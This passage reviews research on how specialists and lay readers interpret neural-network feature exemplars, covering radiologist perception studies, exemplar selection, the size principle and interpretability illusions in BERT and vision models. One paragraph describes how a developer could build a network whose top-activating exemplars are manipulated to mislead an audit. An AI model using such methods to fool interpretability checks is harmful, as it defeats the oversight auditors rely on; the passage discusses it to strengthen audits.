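The left side is the probability of choosing a set of examples to teach the network's answer. It grows with the chance that a learner shown only those examples would reach the same answer. The last term limits the choice to sets with one example of each outcome. Folke and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets for an X-ray and picked one from which the learner was almost certain to reach the network's answer. That learner was a computer program with the same design as the network, so the examples might not be enough to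 teach a person.

Participants correctly predicted the network's diagnosis on an average of 6 of 8 X-rays, and everyone scored between 5 and 7. Folke and colleagues had arranged for the network to be wrong on half of the X-rays, so a perfect diagnostician who assumed the network was always right would have scored only 4. Participants must therefore have used information about the network itself.

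That information may not have come from the examples. Before predicting, participants also saw a heatmap of the X-ray that showed the network's estimated probability of pneumothorax at each pixel. A bright patch on such a map nearly reveals the answer. Someone with no medical training could probably use it too, but Folke and colleagues had no lay group.

They did test the examples separately in a second task, where participants saw the network's answer and decided whether to certify the network for similar images. Half the trials included examples and heatmaps, and the other half only a heatmap. The examples made no reliable difference. Overall, participants certified the network in 72% of the cases where it was right and 39% of those where it was wrong. In 16 of the 25 cases where they certified it despite a wrong answer, they gave agreeing with the network as a reason, so they had probably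 made the same mistake. People also tend to expect a model to judge as they would, a bias discussed in a later section.

Domain expertise shows most clearly in the participants' comments. Some refused to certify the network even though it had got the X-ray right, because it had done badly on lungs with previous surgery or another disease. A lay reader could not have made that objection, because it requires recognising an operated lung and knowing that hospitals see many of them. An audit needs specialists for this kind of judgement.

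### Prototypes of single attributes

The examples most like feature exemplars come from a study of lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) used a network designed with separate parts for attributes that radiologists use, such as roundness or spiky edges. For each attribute, the network gives a score and a prototype, a stored image that represents that score. A prototype illustrates one part of the network, much as exemplars illustrate one feature. The main difference is that readers already know what the part is meant to represent.

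Six radiologists, four of them with more than nine years' experience, rated how likely 36 nodules were to be malignant. For a third of the nodules they saw only the network's rating, for another third they also saw the attribute scores, and for the rest they saw scores and prototypes. The network was wrong on half of the 36 nodules, although its normal accuracy is about 93%.

When the network was right, the radiologists were most accurate with prototypes. When it was wrong, they were least accurate with prototypes, while scores alone made little difference. They also tended to become more confident in its wrong ratings as they saw more explanation. So prototypes seem to have made the network's ratings more persuasive, right or wrong, even to readers who assess such nodules every day or every week.

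The study is too small to show how strong this effect is. Each kind of explanation was shown with different nodules and only six of the network's errors, so one or two difficult nodules could have shifted the result. The radiologists also had to work from flat images without the patient's history, whereas they normally scroll through a three-dimensional scan, so they may have relied on the network more than they would at work.

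Three of the six said that prototypes helped them judge malignancy, while five said the scores did. One said the prototypes could draw attention to parts of a nodule that a radiologist had at first overlooked. That would help someone who knows what spiky edges imply more than someone who doesn't.

### The missing comparison

The experiments measured differences between familiar and unfamiliar material for the same people, between radiologists and other physicians in how useful they found right and wrong advice, and between doctors and medical students in how much they depended on a model. None gave specialists and lay people the same exemplars of a network feature and then checked both groups' readings against the network. Wu and colleagues showed specialists exemplars from mammogram networks but had no lay group for comparison.

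*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), a study of explanations for image-recognition models, separates the two kinds of expertise. The researchers recruited 24 people according to their knowledge of machine learning and of birds, with six in each of the four combinations. This is the right design for testing whether a birdwatcher reads pictures of birds differently from a programmer. But with only 12 people on each side of a comparison, it can reliably detect only large differences, much like the 23-person experiment on technical expertise.

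If the result with numerals applies to features, the gap between specialists and lay readers should depend on the test images. An experiment in which people only had to tell white specks from smooth tissue might show no difference, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that specialists aren't needed.

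## How trained radiologists see images

Part of a radiologist's skill is knowing where to look. People reading exemplars with heatmaps hardly need this ability, because the heatmap already shows them. The benefit of hiring radiologists as auditors' readers therefore depends partly on how much of their skill is still useful when they don't have to search. Psychologists have studied radiologists' skill for decades, but not on network features.

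### Taking in the whole image and ignoring most of it

According to the holistic account, an experienced radiologist takes in a whole X-ray almost at once and compares it with a stored sense of how healthy and diseased bodies look. Anything that looks abnormal stands out, and the radiologist then examines it closely. Beginners lack this first impression and have to search piece by piece.

The information-reduction account, which is compatible with the previous one, holds that experts learn with practice to skip whatever is irrelevant to the question, such as healthy lung tissue when they are looking for a tumour. This saves time, but it can also make them miss an unexpected finding.

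Much of the evidence comes from eye tracking. *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2017) reviews studies in which experts' eyes usually reached an abnormality sooner than novices' did, and experts looked directly at only 15–20% of the image on average. In one early experiment, radiologists saw chest X-rays for a fifth of a second and detected 70% of the abnormalities. That is too short to move the eyes to the right place, so the radiologists can't have found the abnormalities by searching.

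Radiologists read images less accurately without an overview of the whole image. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung nodules either in a whole chest X-ray or in six sections of it. They raised more false alarms when they saw the X-ray in sections.

The largest study of how these habits develop is *Expertise development in volumetric image interpretation of radiology residents* (Van Montfort, Kok and colleagues, 2020). A CT scan is a stack of images that readers scroll through, and the study analysed how about 650 Dutch trainees scrolled during exams over five years. Trainees at the start spent about 20% of their time on long sweeps through more than half the stack, which the researchers took as a sign of forming an overall impression. With each year of training, this share fell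 by about one percentage point and the share of time spent on the relevant images rose by 1.7 points.

Both changes fit the theories, but neither measure predicted whether a trainee got the diagnosis right. Eye movements can also be a poor guide to accuracy. Waite and colleagues report a study of radiographers, who take X-rays and check their technical quality but don't diagnose. The radiographers' eye movements did not differ significantly from those of senior radiologists, yet they were less accurate than even the trainee radiologists, so looking in the right places evidently isn't enough to recognise what is there.

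### Does the first glimpse help?

If a first impression guides the search, a glimpse of the image beforehand should make it easier. Litchfield and Donovan tested this in an experiment that Sheridan and Reingold discuss at length. Participants saw either a medical image or a meaningless pattern for a quarter of a second. They then searched the medical image through a small window that followed their gaze, with the rest of the image hidden.

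The glimpse did not make experts or novices more accurate, and in some cases they did worse with it. Experts who saw only chest X-rays seemed to find the abnormality a little more efficiently, but the difference was not significant.

Sheridan and Reingold think the window may explain this. They believe radiologists keep updating their overall impression throughout the search and use the tissue around a suspicious spot to judge whether it is abnormal. The glimpse may have drawn attention to harmless lookalikes that participants then couldn't rule out through the window. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The experiment still counts against the simplest version of the holistic account, in which the first glance alone explains radiologists' skill.

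Radiologists also seem to get a vaguer impression, which researchers call the gist. After a brief look, they can often tell that something is wrong without being able to say where. They can do this even when they see only the healthy half of an abnormal image. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, 23 breast specialists looked at 200 mammograms for half a second each and rated how likely they would be to recall the patient. Forty of the mammograms showed no visible cancer but came from women who later developed it, and the specialists could still sense something abnormal in them. They can't have been responding to a lesion that someone could crop out and show separately.

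### Whole X-rays and marked spots

In *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* (2022), Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues compared radiologists' skill on tasks that did and did not require an overall impression of the image. They tested 16 radiologists, who had each examined more than 10,000 X-rays, and 18 final-year medical students.

They scored both groups by d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which measures how well someone can tell two kinds of image apart, whatever their leaning towards one answer:

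d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of abnormal images that a person calls abnormal, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal images that the person calls abnormal. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 31% becomes about −0.5, 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5 and 84% becomes about 1. The measure d′ is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), so someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. A reader who calls 69% of abnormal images and 31% of normal ones abnormal has a d′ of about 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. Another reader, who is quicker to suspect disease, has 84% hits and 50% false alarms, and a d′ of about 1 − 0 = 1. The two are equally good at telling abnormal images from normal ones.

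In the early experiment, the radiologists detected 70% of abnormalities at a glance, with a d′ of about 1, so they must also have called roughly a third of the normal X-rays abnormal.

In the first experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, participants saw a chest X-ray for 200 or 500 milliseconds and said whether it was abnormal. Half of the X-rays were upside down. An upside-down X-ray contains all the same shapes, but they are not where an expert expects them. Psychologists also turn faces upside down to disrupt people's recognition of them.

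The students were guessing throughout. Radiologists beat chance even when they saw an X-ray for only 200 milliseconds, but they did much worse when the X-rays were upside down. With 500 milliseconds, they improved on upright X-rays, reaching a d′ of about 1.5, but not on upside-down ones. Across the experiment, their d′ was about 1 higher than the students'.

In the second experiment, a small red star showed participants where to look. It appeared for one second, followed by the X-ray, and participants said whether that spot was a nodule. The students now did better than chance, and the radiologists' advantage shrank to about 0.6. Neither turning the X-rays upside down nor allowing extra time made a difference to either group.

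For readers who favoured neither answer, the published figures correspond to roughly 69% correct for radiologists and 50% for the comparison group on whole X-rays, and 80% and 71% on marked spots. Radiologists were still clearly better when they knew where to look, but their lead in percentage points was about half as large.

The star may not be the only reason for the change. The first experiment included large, complicated abnormalities such as pneumonia and tuberculosis, while the second used only nodules, which are fairly uniform. Bilalić and colleagues acknowledge that a more complex abnormality might be harder to recognise upside down even when its location is marked. They also note that the first task was too hard for the students, and that people may simply be sensitive to an unfamiliar orientation, without losing holistic processing.

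Other experiments found a similar effect of inversion, though not always a large one. In a mammogram study described by Bilalić and colleagues, turning the images upside down reduced experienced radiologists' d′ by about 0.3 but did not measurably reduce trainees'. When the task was to recognise emotions in faces, inversion reduced d′ by about 1 in both groups. The effect may be smaller for medical images because a chest X-ray or mammogram never becomes as familiar as a face.

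### Does the skill carry over to other images?

Radiologists' skill with medical images doesn't seem to extend to images in general. Waite and colleagues report that radiologists were no better than lay people at finding Waldo in the children's books. When doctors ranging from interns to senior radiologists searched maps for hospitals or looked for the odd shape in a group, the more experienced ones did no better. Sheridan and Reingold add that radiologists and medical students were equally good at noticing repeated pictures of faces, rooms and tools. Even skill at reading chest X-rays doesn't transfer directly to mammograms, so an auditor who needs someone to read mammogram exemplars should look for a radiologist who specializes in breast imaging.

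Fingerprint examiners are a useful comparison because their job is to decide whether two unfamiliar images match. In *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task*, Searston and Tangen (2017) asked 16 examiners and 16 undergraduates to find the one fingerprint of a different type among 40. The examiners succeeded 92% of the time and the students 32%. When the task was to find the one face of the other sex among upside-down faces, the examiners scored 74% and the students 61%, but the difference was not significant.

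Searston and Tangen concluded that the skill doesn't generalise to an unfamiliar kind of image. But with 16 people in each group, the experiment would miss a true difference of that size about half the time. The examiners also took almost twice as long over the faces as the students did, so they may just have been more careful. In a second experiment, participants had 400 milliseconds to compare two images. Examiners again did better only with fingerprints, but both groups were close to guessing on the upside-down faces, so a difference in skill there would have been hard to detect.

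*The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search* also found that fingerprint examiners searched more efficiently than novices only in fingerprints. They lost this advantage when the researchers scrambled the structure of the prints, and when the examiners had to find details that are of little use in their normal work.

A larger study, *Jack of all trades, master of one* (Growns, Dunn and colleagues, 2024), found more transfer. It tested 85 forensic examiners who specialised in faces, fingerprints or firearms, along with 93 novices. In four tasks, participants decided whether pairs of images came from the same source, and one task used unfamiliar prints from invented stamping tools.

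| Images compared | Specialists in that field (d′) | Examiners from the other fields (d′) | Novices (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.19 | 1.91 | 1.65 |
| Fingerprints | 2.91 | 1.60 | 0.38 |
| Cartridge cases | 3.39 | 3.16 | 2.31 |
| Invented stamps | none | 2.29 | 1.41 |

Specialists did best in their own field, but examiners did better than novices in the other fields too. It isn't clear why. They may have learned a way of comparing images that works for any subject, or people who are good at comparing images may be more likely to choose this career. Growns and colleagues recruited fewer examiners than planned and changed their analysis as a result, so they advise caution about the findings.

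Practice at comparison might therefore help someone read exemplars from a subject they know nothing about. That help is limited, though, since examiners from other fields scored only about halfway between novices and specialists on fingerprints. Radiologists may not have this general advantage at all. In a study that Sheridan and Reingold cite, they performed much like lay people when comparing non-medical images in a task that closely resembled medical imaging.

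### Do radiologists agree on which lesions look alike?

If radiologists saw different similarities among a feature's exemplars than other readers did, the choice of reader would matter even before anyone tried to name the feature.

On average, radiologists don't seem to judge the similarity of images differently from people without their training. In *Experimental determination of subjective similarity for pairs of clustered microcalcifications on mammograms*, 13 breast radiologists, 10 general radiologists and 10 non-radiologists rated how similar the calcifications looked in 114 pairs of images. Individual ratings varied considerably, but the three groups' average ratings agreed well, with correlations between 0.785 and 0.846, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

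Individual readers are much less reliable. In *Image Similarity Ranking of Focal Computed Tomography Liver Lesions*, Faruque, Antani and colleagues had ten people, two of them with medical training, rank 45 pairs of liver images by similarity. The typical agreement between two readers was 0.37 on Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two rankings match. So if one reader thought pair A was more alike than pair B, another reader agreed about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

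Readers also outlined what they thought was the lesion, and agreement rose to about 79% for images where they had outlined the same region. Much of their disagreement about similarity may therefore have come from comparing different parts of the image. A heatmap could show readers which part to compare, but marking the lesion isn't always enough. Readers agreed slightly less on a separate set of images that already had arrows or outlines than on the unmarked ones. Faruque and colleagues suspect that the different kinds of marking confused people.

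Specialists also disagree with one another. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, two radiologists rated how closely chest scans retrieved by a computer resembled the original. One gave 53% of the scans a 4 or 5 out of 5, and the other gave 76% of them those scores. Averages across several readers are far more stable. In *Comparison of the Subjective Similarity for Pairs of Lesions*, Kumazawa, Muramatsu and colleagues found correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 between average ratings and average rankings of the same pairs. If an auditor asks only one radiologist what nine exemplars have in common, the answer may reflect that radiologist's judgment as much as the feature itself.

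But readers can agree that two clusters of calcifications look alike without all knowing what the shapes mean for the diagnosis.

### What a cropped exemplar leaves out

A highlighted patch on an exemplar shows the reader where to look, as the mark on the X-ray did in the second experiment by Bilalić and colleagues. If their result applies to exemplars, the highlighting removes part of radiologists' advantage over other people. It may not apply, because the experiment involved nodules and split-second views, whereas people can study exemplars for as long as they like.

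A crop removes even more than the red star did, because the star left the rest of the X-ray in view. Waite and colleagues describe research on mammograms in which trainees and experienced specialists were drawn to similar areas, but the trainees were worse at judging a suspicious spot against the rest of the breast. If only the spot is visible, the specialist can't make that comparison either. Losing the surrounding tissue may not matter much for a simple nodule, since Bilalić and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes to that tissue had little effect on how well people identified one. It should matter more for a feature that responds to distorted tissue, which a reader can only recognise by knowing how the tissue around it normally runs. Showing the whole image beside the crop may restore some of this context.

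Cropping an image tightly doesn't remove all of a radiologist's advantage over lay readers. Participants in the marked-spot experiment only had to say whether something was a nodule, while someone who names a feature has to choose among many possible descriptions. The Kannada numerals in the previous section didn't require searching either, yet readers who didn't know the script did badly with them. If lay readers do match radiologists on cropped exemplars, an auditor still shouldn't assume they would match them on whole images.

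Highlighting might help radiologists notice when a feature responds to something they have learned to ignore, such as a label at the edge of the film. Without a heatmap, a radiologist might study the lungs in all nine exemplars and never consider the label.

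## Choosing the exemplars and laying them out

Before cropping and highlighting the exemplars, an auditor decides which images to search and which part of the ranking to show. Mistakes in these earlier choices are harder to notice because the nine images can still look coherent.

### The probe dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers, one per neuron, and looked up the sentences that activated a neuron most. When they searched questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about what songs meant. When they searched Wikipedia, the top sentences began with the dates of historical events. When they searched novels, the top sentences described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. Someone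 with only one of these collections could have named the neuron confidently, but the name would have depended on the collection.

Neuron 221 was typical. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, but also for 27 of 33 random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. Coherent exemplars are therefore poor evidence that a feature is a meaningful part of the network. When the sentences were drawn at random, both annotators found a pattern in 4 of 29 sets and only one did in another 11, so a single reader would have seen a pattern in about a third of these sets.

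Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the shifting meanings by the way BERT arranges sentences. If the 768 numbers are treated as coordinates, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and each text collection largely occupies its own region. A neuron corresponds to a direction in this space, like north-east on a map. The Quora questions furthest north-east tend to lie close together, so they share a topic. The Wikipedia sentences furthest north-east also lie close together, but in another part of the map, so they share a different topic. A reader who names one of these topics is describing a region of the map, and the topic may have little to do with the neuron's direction.

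A few outliers can also dominate the rankings. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. When Bolukbasi and colleagues excluded these outliers, the neurons' meanings still changed between collections. Even so, an auditor should check whether the same images recur across features.

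Something similar happens with images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons of a scene-recognition network twice, using a different collection of photographs each time. They used Bau and colleagues' automatic method, which picks the concept that best overlaps with the regions a neuron highlights. Sixty of the neurons received very different labels with the two collections. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool-table" with one and "horse" with the other.

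Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether these neurons might respond to several things, but the label from one collection usually fell below the method's minimum score in the other. Some of the disagreement probably comes from vocabulary, because the method can only choose concepts that someone has marked in the collection, whereas a human reader can use any word. The result therefore doesn't imply that half of all human readings would change too. The collections also differ in content, which would affect any reader. Dogs appear in 12% of the photographs in one and 0.5% in the other, or roughly 1,200 photographs against 100. The first collection therefore has many more dog photographs that could fill the top nine for a feature that responds to fur.

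Medical collections can have larger gaps. The CT and MRI images in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* exclude pathological cases. If a feature responded mainly to tumours, its exemplars from this collection would show something else, perhaps a harmless structure with similar edges. A radiologist could describe those exemplars accurately and still be wrong about the feature.

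Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, while Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. An audit can do both by using images like the training data, which show what the feature probably learned to respond to, and images from the hospital that will use the model, which show what it responds to there. If readers give both sets of exemplars the same name, auditors can be more confident in that name.

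Pooling all the images is less informative, because a single source may still supply all of the top nine. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses a mixed text collection and reports how many of its component datasets contributed to each set of top passages. An auditor could similarly count the hospitals, scanners and patients behind nine X-rays. If all nine came from one scanner, that would be a reason to look further before asking anyone to name the feature.

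### Why the top of the ranking misleads

People learn concepts well from a few examples, but they rely on an assumption about where the examples came from. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) taught 22 adults invented words such as "fep" using one or three labelled pictures. The adults then picked out the other feps from 24 new pictures. The percentages below are averages across trials with animals, vegetables and vehicles, but dogs are used as the example for all of them.

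| Pictures labelled "fep" | Other Dalmatians chosen | Other dogs chosen | Other animals chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Three Dalmatians | 95% | 16% | 1% |

When shown one Dalmatian labeled "fep", most people thought the word meant dog, but after seeing three they thought it meant Dalmatian, even though both meanings fit all three examples. Xu and Tenenbaum explain this as a response to a suspicious coincidence, since three randomly chosen feps would be unlikely to be the same breed if "fep" meant any dog.

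They express the idea with Bayes' rule. The probability that a reader should give to a hypothesis *h* after seeing examples *X* is proportional to how plausible it was beforehand, *P*(*h*), times how well it predicts the examples:

*P*(*h* | *X*) ∝ *P*(*X* | *h*) × *P*(*h*)

If someone draws *n* examples at random from a concept that covers |*h*| items, each item has a probability of 1/|*h*| of coming up each time, so

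*P*(*X* | *h*) = (1/|*h*|)ⁿ

provided that all the examples fit the concept; otherwise the probability is zero. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. Smaller concepts predict the examples better, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Suppose a feature's nine exemplars all show tyres. The probe dataset contains 100 images of tyres and 2,000 images with curved edges, including the tyres. If the nine were a random sample of what the feature responds to, the odds in favour of "tyres" over "curved edges" would be

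(1/100)⁹ ÷ (1/2,000)⁹ = 20⁹ ≈ 512 billion to one.

Even a reader who had thought "curved edges" a thousand times more plausible beforehand should then choose "tyres".

But the researcher picked these images by rank. A tyre feature would have nine tyres at the top of its ranking, and so would a curve feature if tyres happened to have the strongest curves. In that case, both hypotheses predict the same nine images, so the images support neither over the other. In practice, a reader may not know whether tyres would activate a curve feature most. If the chance of that is one in ten, nine tyres favour "tyres" by ten to one, which is useful evidence but far weaker than 512 billion to one. Showing twenty tyres would hardly help, because if tyres have the strongest curves, the next eleven images would be tyres too.

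Images from further down the ranking are much more informative. The dataset has only 100 tyres, so the image at rank 150 has to show something else. The label "curved edges" looks right if that image is a dinner plate that activates the feature almost as strongly as the tyres do, while "tyres" looks right if the activation has dropped to nearly nothing.

Alternatively, the auditor can draw the exemplars at random from all the images that activate the feature above some threshold, which makes the assumption behind the size principle true. For a curve feature, only one image in twenty would show a tyre, and most samples of nine would include no more than one. But weak activations may be noise, and the 2023 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that readers find less extreme images harder to work with. A reasonable compromise is to show the top nine alongside random samples from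 several lower bands, each labelled with its range of activations.

In BERT, much information about a neuron can lie outside its top ten sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided sentences into fifths by how strongly they activated a neuron, then counted common words in each fifth. Within a single text collection, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall across the five groups, against 1.7% expected by chance. About 1.6% showed a trend in the same direction in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. Some neurons therefore had a consistent relationship with certain words, which would have been hard to find from only the ten most activating sentences.

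A developer may also want to mislead an audit. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) argues that it is possible to build networks with misleading top-activating images. For example, a developer could suppress a deceptive signal for activations up to the 95th percentile of natural inputs, so that it affected only the top of the range. Exemplars from the middle of the range would expose this trick, but a developer who knew which band the auditor planned to use could target that one instead.

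### Do readers allow for how someone chose the images?

People can adjust to a biased selection when they understand it. In a follow-up that Xu and Tenenbaum describe, some learners saw three similar objects that the experimenter had chosen and labelled. Others saw one labelled object and chose two more themselves, with a sticker for the children if both were right. This second group naturally picked similar objects, so their three examples were much the same as the first group's but were no longer a random sample of the word's meaning. Both adults and preschoolers in the second group gave the word a broader meaning than those in the first.

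In *Sampling frames, Bayesian inference and inductive reasoning*, Hayes, Banner and Navarro compared examples selected for belonging to a category with examples selected for having a property. People generalised more narrowly from examples selected for a property. Feature exemplars are also selected this way, since an image is included only if it activates the feature. Some narrowness is therefore justified, because if plates activated the feature as strongly as tyres, a few plates should have appeared. But the ranking also excludes plates that activate the feature slightly less, and readers can allow for that only if they know about the ranking.

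Readers may not find extreme images suspicious. Lynch, Coley and Medin's *Tall is typical* (2000) asked tree experts and novices to rate how good an example of a tree various trees were, and closeness to the average didn't determine either group's ratings. Someone used to thinking of an unusually fine specimen as the best example of its kind may see the top-ranked images the same way. Auditors should therefore tell readers how they chose the images and how many others activate the feature.

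### How many exemplars, and how varied?

In experiments by Borowski and colleagues, nine reference images helped people more than one did, but adding images from the same extreme doesn't correct the bias of selecting only from that extreme. Layout may also matter. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) found that people inferred a narrow meaning for a new word from several similar examples only when they saw the examples all at once, and this held with six examples as well as three. The usual grid of nine also shows its images all at once. Showing them one at a time might make people less likely to choose a narrow name, but it would also make comparison harder, and the experiment tested words rather than network features.

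Near-duplicates are a more obvious problem. The medical collection mentioned above contains 909,873 images from 1,844 scans, or almost 500 slices per scan. Neighbouring slices of one patient look nearly identical, so a feature's top nine images could all come from the same few centimetres of one body. A reader couldn't tell which of the many things those images share had activated the feature.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* deals with this by showing MedGemma, which writes the descriptions, only the five most dissimilar of the top twenty images. Given the same images, a second copy of MedGemma picked the right description for 83 of 100 features from one network and 70 of 100 from another. The features tested were those that scored as most focused on a single concept. We can't tell how much the varied selection helped, because there was no comparison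 with the plain top five.

Variety within the top twenty also doesn't make up for ignoring the rest of the range. The same researchers trained their sparse autoencoders to produce both coarse and fine features. For one network, the typical coarse feature was active on about 40,000 images, so the top twenty are one in 2,000 of them. For the other, the typical fine feature was active on 152, so the top twenty are about one in eight. The top twenty might represent a fine feature quite well but would reveal very little about a coarse one.

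Choosing for variety can also distort how common each trigger seems. Suppose that eighteen of a feature's top twenty images show a heart and two show a printed label. The two labels look least like the other images, so both will probably be among the five. Labels would then make up 40% of the display but only 10% of the top twenty. Choosing for variety is useful for finding a second trigger if the reader also learns how common that trigger is.

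People usually generalize a property more widely when the examples that share it are very different from each other. According to Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, this effect depends on people believing that a helpful person chose the examples. Readers who think a computer produced the images blindly may therefore ignore the variety that an auditor deliberately included.

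### Images that don't activate the feature

Weakly activating images helped readers in the forced-choice experiments, but images from the very bottom of the ranking usually differ from the exemplars in every way. If the exemplars show tyres and the contrasting images show clear skies, a reader can't tell from the contrast whether the feature responds to tyres, curves or black rubber.

An inactive image is far more informative if it resembles the exemplars. In Xu and Tenenbaum's framework, a single negative example rules out every hypothesis that includes it, so one Labrador that isn't a fep shows that "fep" doesn't mean "dog". Likewise, a sharply curved plate that leaves the feature inactive would nearly rule out "curved edges", though not completely, because features respond by degrees and something else in the photograph might have suppressed the activation. To find such images, an auditor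 can list plausible names for the feature, search the probe dataset for images that fit one name but not another, and show those with low activations. This takes some judgement, and a specialist may think of contrasts that a programmer would miss, such as calcified arteries for a feature that seems to respond to diseased ducts.

### Crops, whole images and heatmaps

There is little evidence on these choices. In the covered-image experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, blurring everything except the most important patch did not make exemplars more useful. The experiment tested online workers on everyday photographs, so the result may not hold for radiologists.

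The researchers who worked with CT and MRI slices cropped each one to its centre before the network processed it, so nothing outside the crop could have affected the activation. An auditor who crops an exemplar afterwards may cut away part of the cause. If a feature responds to a bright spot only near the edge of the breast, nine tight crops will show only the bright spots. The safest display is the image as the network received it, with an enlarged crop beside it.

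Heatmaps carry a similar risk because of their colour scale. If the software scales each map to its own maximum, every image gets a bright region, even if it barely activates the feature. An activation of 20 and one of 0.2 would then look equally bright. Using a common scale for all the images of a feature avoids this, and printing the activation under each image is easy. An auditor should also use one style of marking throughout, since Faruque and colleagues suspected that mixing arrows and outlines had confused their readers.

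### Would specialists name features too narrowly?

A radiologist's clinical term can be too narrow for a feature, and the size principle shows how strongly the radiologist could favour it. Suppose that 500 mammogram patches in the probe dataset show small bright specks, 50 of those show fine linear branching calcifications, and all nine exemplars come from the 50. A radiologist who treats the nine as a random sample should prefer the clinical term by a factor of 10⁹. A lay reader who doesn't know the term will say "bright specks", which is the better name if the branching calcifications are merely the brightest specks.

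This is a prediction, and the relevant studies didn't use network features, but research on naming fits it. Tanaka (2005) notes that a novice looks at a bird and thinks "bird", while a birdwatcher thinks "sparrow" or even "chipping sparrow". Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, found that experts distinguish specific categories in their own field as clearly as everyday ones.

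However, having finer categories doesn't always lead people to generalise more narrowly. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, repeated the "fep" experiment and asked parents which categories their children knew. Children who knew fewer categories extended the word to other kinds of dog, pepper or truck 26% of the time after one example and never after three. Children who knew more showed no such drop, and a second experiment had much the same result. The Bayesian model had predicted the opposite. This is only weak evidence about radiologists, because a four-year-old who knows several breeds of dog isn't a specialist, and the adults Xu and Tenenbaum tested did narrow their guesses.

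Experts on fish and trees sometimes generalise on a different basis from novices. *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction* (Coley, Shafto and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which commercial fishermen and students learned that two sea creatures shared a new disease and chose which others would have it. The fishermen chose more creatures than the students, especially predators that eat the infected ones. When the two creatures shared only an unspecified property, the fishermen relied on similarity, as the students did. In another study, American tree experts judged which of two pairs of diseased trees was better evidence that all trees would catch the disease. They didn't favour the more varied pair, and 56% of their explanations mentioned causes or ecology. Students who answered similar questions about mammals chose the more varied pair 96% of the time.

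A radiologist who knows only that a feature responds to some images is in much the same position as a fisherman reasoning about an unspecified property, and may well judge the images by appearance. If the auditor adds that the feature raises the cancer score, the radiologist may look for a disease that could connect the images. That interpretation could be too broad, covering signs of one disease that look quite different and that the network doesn't treat alike. Auditors can reduce this risk by asking for a description before revealing what the feature does in the model.

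Time pressure may also change specialists' readings. Coley and colleagues asked musicians and composers to rate arguments about which composers use a certain technique. The general similarity of the composers in an argument affected the experts' ratings when they had to answer quickly, as it did for novices, but made no reliable difference when they had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Each group had only 11 experts, but a radiologist who has to get through fifty features in an hour may read them much as a lay person would.

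## Having specialists name features

Two surveys from 2018 are still the clearest examples of specialists naming a network's features from exemplars. In the second survey, the specialists named most of the features they saw, often in standard clinical terms. But neither survey tested whether the names were right, and much of the medical work since has used software to name features instead.

### Two surveys of mammogram features

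In the first survey, Wu and colleagues showed their three specialists a preview of each unit, with several top-activating patches and the responsive regions highlighted. Clicking on the preview opened a page with more patches and the whole mammogram, where the specialists described each phenomenon they recognized and how it was associated with breast cancer. To avoid fatigue, they could stop after any unit and continue later.

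Seeing the whole mammogram restores some of the context that a specialist loses with a cropped exemplar. The preview is riskier because readers could form an idea of the unit from it and then look for patches that confirm that idea, a bias discussed in the next section.

Asking about each phenomenon separately let readers report that a unit was mixed. Many units seemed to show only one thing. Others showed masses together with calcifications, and some had no clear connection with breast cancer and looked spurious. But a unit unrelated to cancer can still respond to something real. The readers named one unit "pectoralis muscle". This muscle often appears in mammograms, and an auditor might well want to know that a cancer detector has a unit for it.

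Wu and colleagues then compared the names of 134 units with BI-RADS, the standard American vocabulary for breast imaging, and found a large overlap. Because the networks had learned only from patches labeled positive or negative for cancer, the researchers took the overlap as a sign that the networks had come to use many of the same categories as radiologists. They may be right, but some overlap was likely whatever the units responded to, because people trained in BI-RADS wrote the names. The three specialists were also authors of the paper.

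The second survey, by Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMiner*, had a better way of choosing units. The network sorted patches into normal, benign and malignant, and its last convolutional layer had 2,048 units, too many to name by hand. The researchers calculated how much each unit contributed to each decision:

influence = the unit's highest activation on the image × the unit's weight for the chosen class

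The twenty units that were most often influential in malignant decisions accounted for 76% of the places among each image's eight most influential units. The equivalent figures were 70% for benign decisions and 59% for normal ones. Specialists can therefore cover much of what drives the network's answers by naming 60 units, twenty for each class, which is 3% of the layer.

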